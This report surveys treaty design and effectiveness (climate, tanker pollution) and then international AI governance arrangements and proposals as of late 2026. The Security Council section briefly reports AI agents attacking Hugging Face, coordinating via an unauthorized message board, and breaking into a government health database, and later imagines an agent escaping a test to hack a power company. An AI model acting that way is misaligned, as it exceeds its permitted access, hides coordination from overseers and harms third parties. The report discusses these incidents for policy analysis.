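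UNEP expects the world to warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments keep their promises and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Anne Olhoff, the assessment's lead author, said the change in American policy would probably add a tenth of a degree. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges.

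Still, the warming experts expect under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, as Health Policy Watch noted. The Paris Agreement may have contributed, because its regular deadlines give campaigners and foreign governments a target to hold each country to. But solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and governments would have built some of it without a treaty. Almost every country is in the agreement, so researchers have no good comparison group for measuring its effect.

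The Paris Agreement fits the idea that broad agreements are shallow, but the Kyoto Protocol is not a clear example of a narrow, deep one. Its emissions limits were legally binding but changed little, because the United States stayed out, Canada could leave before it had to make up for its excess emissions, and Russia could meet its limit without effort.

### The EU's carbon border charge

Since 1 January 2026, the European Union has applied a charge to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity for the carbon dioxide emitted abroad in making them. Importers must buy certificates whose price follows that of the permits European factories need. They will first pay in 2027, for goods they imported in 2026. If the producer has paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

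The charge is meant to limit leakage. For years the EU gave heavy industry most of its permits free because it feared that production would move abroad. It is phasing out these free permits by 2034 and raising the charge on imports as it does so. The EU can therefore have a deeper policy at home without waiting for everyone else to adopt one.

Europe's carbon border charge also gives other countries a reason to price carbon, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. But the incentive is much weaker than in Nordhaus's climate club, because the charge covers only a few products and depends on their carbon content. The Asian Development Bank estimated in 2024 that the charge would reduce global emissions by less than 0.2 percent.

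Some countries have acted at least partly in response. Turkey, which sells a great deal of steel to Europe, has passed a law creating its own carbon market, and Britain plans a similar border charge from 2027. But India calls the charge unfair to poorer countries, Russia opened a WTO case against it in 2025, and the United States has asked for more flexibility, which the EU has promised to consider. It is too early to measure the charge's effect on emissions, since importers have not yet paid for their first certificates.

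### Oil from tankers

Shipping is a better test of how much a rule's design matters, because the same countries adopted two rules for one problem. After delivering crude oil, tankers used to fill some of their tanks with seawater for balance and wash out others. The water mixed with leftover oil, and crews pumped it into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average tanker had about 400 tons of leftover oil per voyage and that a million tons or more reached the sea each year.

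One rule limited the oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, or about 7 tons for a ship that carried 100,000 tons. The tanker also had to discharge less than 60 litres a mile and leave no visible oil near the coast. The other rule required most new large tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, though older ones could instead install a system that washed tanks with crude oil.

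Shipowners should have preferred the discharge limits on cost alone. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling saved about $17,000 of oil per voyage. But much of that saving went to the owner of the oil, who often didn't own the ship. Most shipping countries opposed the equipment rule but accepted it, largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

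*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) reported that owners nevertheless obeyed the equipment rule far more often than the discharge rules. By 1991, 94 percent of large tankers built before 1980 had one of the two systems, and 98 percent of newer ones had the equipment required for their age. No comparable count exists for discharges, because so many happened unseen, but the available estimates pointed to widespread violations.

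Enforcing the discharge limits meant catching a ship in the act. Patrol aircraft could spot an oil slick but often could not prove which ship had left it or how much oil it contained. On the open sea, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and it had little reason to. Oil-exporting countries could have inspected ships at their ports for suspiciously clean tanks, but they gained little by checking because the oil usually washed up on other countries' beaches.

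A missing ballast tank was much harder to hide. The owner needed a shipyard willing to build an illegal ship and a classification society (a private body that inspects and certifies ships) willing to approve it. Without the right papers, the owner would struggle to get insurance or find customers. Inspectors could check the equipment in any port, and the port's government could detain the ship without waiting for the country of registration to act. Detention was a more serious threat than a small fine because an idle tanker loses money every day.

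Inspections by a small group of governments with important ports made a broad treaty on ship pollution more effective, so not every government had to take inspections seriously. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships visiting its ports and share the results. Members also had to apply the pollution rules to ships from countries outside the treaty, so an owner could not avoid the rules just by registering a ship in one of those countries.

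Both rules covered the same industry in the same years, so differences between countries cannot easily explain the gap in compliance. The ballast tanks on new ships are stronger evidence than the changes to older tankers because the tanks brought owners no profit. High oil prices made washing with crude oil profitable on older tankers, so some owners would have installed the equipment anyway.

Installing equipment doesn't guarantee that ships discharge less oil. Estimated discharges from tanker operations fell from about 1.1 million tons a year in the early 1970s to about 160,000 in 1989, but partly because oil shipments declined. Ports and insurers also can't control every ship. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, many with obscure insurers and buyers who don't ask questions.

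### Do treaties work on average?

In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues of quantitative research on whether treaties among more than two countries achieve their aims. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

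The original studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the reviewers converted each result to a common statistical scale. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The reviewers could not detect benefits on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Some results were worse, such as those linking the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour.

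The team then looked for features that made treaties outside trade and finance more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to help, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The team also saw signs that treaties had weaker effects when more countries took part in the negotiations, and thought the compromises needed for consensus might be the reason.

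These findings support Downs and colleagues' view that treaties need enforcement to achieve much, and give some support to the idea that larger negotiations produce weaker rules. But if governments accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, treaties with penalties will look more effective than they are. The finding on transparency is also an average, and individual cases can differ from it. The tanker equipment rule, for example, worked because it was easy to check and because ports could act on what their inspectors found.

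The common scale also has a weakness, because a small effect can score higher than a large one. The reviewers used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A high score therefore means only that an effect is easy to distinguish from zero. Suppose one study finds that a treaty reduced pollution by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.1, and another finds a reduction of 10 percent, with a standard error of 5. The first scores 10 and the second scores 2, although the second estimate is ten times larger.

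Some of the bad results may come from changes in measurement. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter and gained access to more information, so a government could get a worse score without treating people any worse. After correcting for this, he found that human rights had improved over time. In later work, he found that countries that ratified human rights treaties tended to respect those rights more.

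The hardest problem is knowing what would have happened without a treaty. Researchers usually compare members with non-members, or the same country before and after it joins, so they face the same selection problem as studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. If a government ratifies a human rights treaty because it faces unrest and wants foreign approval, repression may rise afterwards for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

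A treaty can also affect non-members, for example by making a cleaner technology cheaper so that they buy it too. Comparing members with non-members will then underestimate the treaty's effect. Once every country has joined, there are no non-members to compare. Researchers can instead compare what the treaty covers with something it does not, as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes. For most treaties, nobody has found such a comparison, and "no measurable effect" may mean only that the available data are not good enough to detect one.

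## Which international AI arrangements exist, and who belongs to them?

Nearly all international agreements on AI are less than three years old, so nobody has had time to measure what they achieve. Most are declarations without legal force. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI model may be or lets foreign inspectors examine one. Governments have instead built a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. Every country can take part in the UN's new bodies on AI, which can discuss the technology but not regulate it. Smaller coalitions have made promises about testing and safety, and the United States and China each lead a group with its own aims.

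| Arrangement | Members | Main absentees | Legal force | Duties | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Cannot make rules | Assess evidence and discuss it | None |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nearly 130 countries | Iran, North Korea | Undecided | None yet; experts have two years to draft rules | Undecided |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the US | China, India, Russia | Binds only those that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to one another |
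| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | China | None | Compare and improve tests | Members test models, mostly with companies' consent |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China | None | None; it is a list of requests | Proposes a body that could enable it |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta | None | Disclose risks, share test results, be able to shut models down | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
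| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, including China, Russia and Brazil | US | Founding treaty | Cooperate on AI | None among its stated aims |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the US, Japan and the EU | China | None | Secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy | None; each member enforces its own policies |
| US-China incident channel | Two countries | Everyone else | Political promise | Communicate about AI incidents | None announced |

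### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where countries can discuss it.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first report came out in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. The panel also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind.

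The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicize the panel's evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under a similar restriction and has had nearly every country as a member, although in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw. The United States also objected to the AI panel, despite its modest role. When the General Assembly approved the AI panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

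The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN members. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. Governments were the only group whose top priority was "capacity-building", which means helping countries get the computers, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This is a reason to doubt that a universal body will restrain frontier AI, since most of its members own very little of the technology and mainly want more of it.

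The two bodies may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year term, and the General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, the council's president that month, called the meeting after incidents over the summer. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel had just described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

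The Security Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, including for people who want to do harm.

The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, including those that object. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all countries to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. In theory it could also require every country to license the developers of dangerous AI models. But the September meeting was a briefing, and either the United States or China could veto any resolution on AI.

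Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." A year earlier, he had told the council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

American domestic policy is consistent with this. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Since the United States does not require its own companies to have a licence, it is unlikely to let an international body require one.

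The United States does cooperate on AI, however. It helped found the network of safety institutes, it leads Pax Silica, and it has agreed with China on an incident channel. None of these arrangements gives anyone authority over American companies. In partial globalism's terms, the United States accepts institutions with a limited membership or subject as long as they have almost no authority.

China took the opposite position at the council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China has long favoured a role for the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It has also objected to rules that a few countries make for everyone else.

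It is hard to tell how much authority China would accept. A government risks little by supporting a universal institution that doesn't exist and that the United States would probably block. A better test would be whether China let foreign experts examine models made by Alibaba or DeepSeek, but no international body has yet had the power to request that access.

### Guterres's proposal

On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The framework is only a proposal. A secretary-general can put a subject on the agenda but needs governments to start a treaty negotiation.

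The timing is also poor. Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to persuade governments for nearly all of the year before the deadline. The Global Dialogue's May session is an obvious place to try, but it falls about halfway through that year. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol took more than six years from the first talks to signature.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

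Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Their talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the treaty's members agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text.

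The members have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Since the convention's members decide by consensus, either could block a treaty at the end of the two years.

In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Few generals thought they needed those lasers, but several armies are already investing heavily in autonomous drones. Inspectors would also find a ban on these drones harder to check than the laser ban, because a drone that needs a human operator's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

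Even a strong treaty would cover only one military use of AI, so it would not affect a company's model that helps criminals attack a hospital.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe helped write it and can join. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified the treaty and so has no duties under it.

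The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. No single country can therefore delay it, as can happen with the nuclear test ban treaty. The drawback is that it can take effect even if no country with a leading AI company ratifies it.

Members must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban. Each member reports its actions to a conference of all the members, which can discuss the reports but cannot punish anyone.

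The duties are strict for government agencies and companies acting on their behalf. Each country can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to other companies or take "other appropriate measures." Negotiators included this choice largely because the United States and some others did not want a treaty to regulate private business. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly exempts research, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

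The convention is therefore binding but requires fairly little, at least for frontier AI. A country with decent human rights laws could join without changing much. The convention would do more in a country whose police or welfare agencies use AI without such safeguards, if that country ratified it.

### The network of safety institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most had set up a public institute to test AI models and study their dangers. China was not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

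Its members try to make their tests comparable. Two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model because they phrase the questions differently, give it different tools or judge its answers by different standards. The institutes have run joint tests to find such differences. Any agreement that limits what a model can do will need measurements that both sides accept, just as the nuclear test bans needed seismometers to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

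The network has no right to examine a model. Its American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on agreements with companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, it reached such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements cover most of the leading American developers, but they are voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline.

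### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council meeting, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the European Commission. The other countries at launch were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open to leaders of other countries.

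The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-release testing by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI models pass certain capability thresholds.

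The request for an institution is the most ambitious idea about frontier AI that so many governments have endorsed. Under this proposal, countries would meet to decide what to do if, for example, models reached an agreed level of skill at designing pathogens. But the signatories promised only to support exploring the idea. They did not say what the thresholds should be, who would test models against them or what would happen after a meeting.

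The signatories also have limited influence over the companies concerned, because none of the 20 countries has jurisdiction over the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the AI Act gives the European Commission legal power over companies that sell in the EU, so its support matters more than a small country's signature.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed another declaration in Paris, known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

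Companies can sign a declaration, although they normally cannot become parties to a treaty. This let the organizers get promises from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI even though the US government did not sign. Google, Meta and every Chinese developer also did not sign.

Some of the promises are fairly specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Including those stages is useful because both of the summer's breaches happened during tests, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format.

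Other promises depend on someone's judgment. Developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company could comply without changing what it does. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, but this has little effect in countries without such standards.

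The passage on incidents is even weaker. The signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help," but they have not agreed to create one. The declaration also has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for deciding whether a signatory has done what it promised.

The Paris Call might still change behavior if journalists and employees use it to embarrass a company that breaks it. That requires a promise clear enough for outsiders to recognize a violation. They could probably recognize one if a developer turned out to have no way to shut down a model in training, but they would find it much harder to show that a company had used too few outside evaluators.

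Of the first 20 countries to back the Finnish-Norwegian call, only five later signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia and Singapore joined the call but are not on the Paris list. France, Britain and Japan signed in Paris but had not joined the call when it launched.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended the ceremony, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization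 founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

A treaty gives the organization a firmer legal basis than the Paris Call or Pax Silica, but treaties can require very little of their members. China says the organization will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, and Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to work together on innovation. These aims do not include limiting what members may develop or inspecting their laboratories.

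Countries with little computing power may still have good reasons to join. In Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building above safety, and China can offer training, cheap models and help with computing. At the Shanghai conference, China's main planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

Tanner and colleagues see the organization as part of a Chinese attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. It could develop in that direction if its members adopted common technical standards that differed from Western ones, or it could become mostly a development agency. With 29 founders, it is far from universal despite its name, though it started with more countries than the Finnish-Norwegian call.

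### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to computer chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) commits members to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security", but it is not legally binding. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, lists Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as the first seven signatories and counts 25 by August 2026. The EU joined in June.

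Ten of the members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's announcement, as carried in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the number as nine, but the State Department's list is better evidence because it names each government.

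The different totals for Pax Silica mostly come from counting different documents:

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 |
| Statement on AI opportunity | June 2026 | 35, including the US |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 |

The countries that signed in San Francisco agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The technologies include materials, software, know-how and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies on protecting both. Five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and security, have been proposed but not yet set up.

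Pax Silica looks more like a club than any other AI group, because its members can expect benefits that outsiders don't get. In July 2026 the State Department offered funding for a system that would certify the origin of chips and minerals so they could move through ports faster. The system is due to start with a trial in Panama, which joined in June, and could later expand to other members.

The group's members have not promised to test AI models or to slow their development. The group could matter for safety mainly because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips. The Netherlands has signed the original declaration but was not among the ten in San Francisco. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

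China regards the group as an attempt to shut it out. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain. The article is propaganda, but the signatories do call themselves "aligned partners" in the declaration, and they want to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors. It would be hard to negotiate safety rules with China through an arrangement meant to reduce dependence on it.

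Even so, these groups share members. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco and were among the first to support the Finnish-Norwegian call. Britain and Japan signed in both San Francisco and Paris. These governments evidently see no conflict between helping the United States protect its lead and asking for international safety rules that it opposes.

### The channel between the United States and China

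The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognized that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement gave either country a way to check what the other was doing.

At a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details.

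An agreement between the United States and China is bilateral, not multilateral, but the UN panel estimates that the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A communication channel between them could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington explaining what had happened, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might stop the officials from retaliating.

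The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent. The two governments set it up in June 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty the following month. The hotline did not cause the treaty, since both governments had become more willing to cooperate after the crisis, but they could agree on the hotline while they were still arguing about inspectors.

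A communication channel between governments works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing for the government responsible, which would have little time to decide whether to admit it.

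## Would partial agreements work for AI?

Partial agreements could reduce some of the risks of AI, but none could limit frontier AI for long without both the United States and China. Such limits are possible because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. But developers need fewer chips each year to train an equally capable model, so an agreement that would work today might fail within a few years.

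### The main proposals

| Design | Founding members | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | Not specified | Accept inspections, audits and limits on the most capable systems | Not specified |
| Chips for Peace | The US and its democratic allies | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous models from outsiders | Expulsion and loss of access to chips |
| Middle-power coalition | Countries other than the US and China | Ban superintelligence and press others to join | Economic pressure |
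| Halt to superintelligence | A coalition led by the US and China | Stop large training runs and some research | Inspections, export controls and sanctions, then stronger measures |
| Regime complex | Different for each institution | Different for each institution | Mostly voluntary at first |
| Narrow agreements first | All countries | Start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Tests and verification still to be worked out |

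In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. It would inspect the most powerful systems, require that they be audited and restrict how companies used them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick recount in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

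The real IAEA has less power than that, since it can't order a country to shut down a reactor. Its inspectors also have an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they can measure a physical quantity, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, while governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a way to enforce an AI agency's standards. The agency would certify countries whose laws met them, and members could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy products made with their AI.

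O'Keefe's plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024) centers on access to chips. A central organization would write safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organization's experts would inspect members, which would also assess one another. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to the best chips and software. Poorer members could receive cash, computing capacity or cheap access to models.

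Sharing these benefits makes membership more attractive, but a country could collect the chips and then leave. O'Keefe also assumes that private companies develop most frontier AI and that their governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be more lenient with their own military projects, or with a company they regard as a national champion.

Other countries could start a partial agreement without the two AI superpowers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, 2025) argues that middle powers should form a coalition against superintelligence and use their combined economic weight to bring in everyone else. Governments have come closest to this with the Finnish-Norwegian call, but its signatories have not threatened anyone with penalties.

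The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could admit other countries with influence over AI.

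The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and coalition officials would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about two years to reach the banned level.

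If a country openly broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt its project. Scher and colleagues do not say how far members should go, but the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is one precedent. They concede that governments are not yet willing to accept such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages.

Klein and Patrick doubt that any one institution could govern AI, and expect a regime complex that would assess the science, set standards, share benefits and protect collective security. Each job could have its own institutions and members, so a scientific panel might include every country while a security agreement included only a few. They warn that such a system could leave gaps. The largest gap in today's arrangements is in collective security, and a regime complex would still need something like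 one of the other designs to fill it.

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The idea is to choose rules that every country can support. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common tests, ways for states to assess frontier models and verify promises, and a system for telling other countries about serious incidents.

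The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method. A ban on using AI to develop them would add little unless it also required governments to make companies block this use of their models. Starting with an agreement that countries can accept has a mixed record. The Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly ended most atmospheric nuclear tests, but governments took another 33 years to write a treaty banning underground tests.

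In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a plan that goes beyond the narrow agreements. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

### How AI compares with ozone and nuclear weapons

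| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Nine countries | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Available within years | None that deters an enemy as well | Less capable models, for some uses |
| Detectability | Secret production shows up in the air | Explosions are easy to detect, but small enrichment plants are not | Large data centers are visible, but research and copied models are not |
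| Choke points | The chemical makers themselves | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Gain from defecting | Slightly cheaper products | A deterrent, usually after years of work | Possibly a large and rapid lead |

Of the conditions that favor a partial agreement, AI best meets two, having few producers and having choke points. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between the two could cover most frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol needed many more members to cover a similar share of CFC use.

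Substitutes are a bigger problem. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product and keep its customers. An AI company can sell a less capable model, but it will lose customers if a rival sells a better one. The company might still accept a limit if its rivals had to accept the same limit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that many employees and some senior executives signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

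The comparison with uranium also breaks down over time. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. If bombs had improved at the same rate, about 100 grams would have been enough after five years, and inspectors would have had to search for amounts that small.

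A trained model is also easy to copy. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

The gain from defecting depends on whether anyone could control the resulting superintelligence. A government that thinks it could may expect a decisive military and economic advantage from building it first, but one that thinks control would fail has little to gain, because the system would threaten its own people too. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will come to believe control would fail. A halt would be far harder to sustain if the two governments disagreed about this.

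### Chips as leverage

The supply of AI chips has choke points beyond TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the chips to their fast memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the whole supply chain's value.

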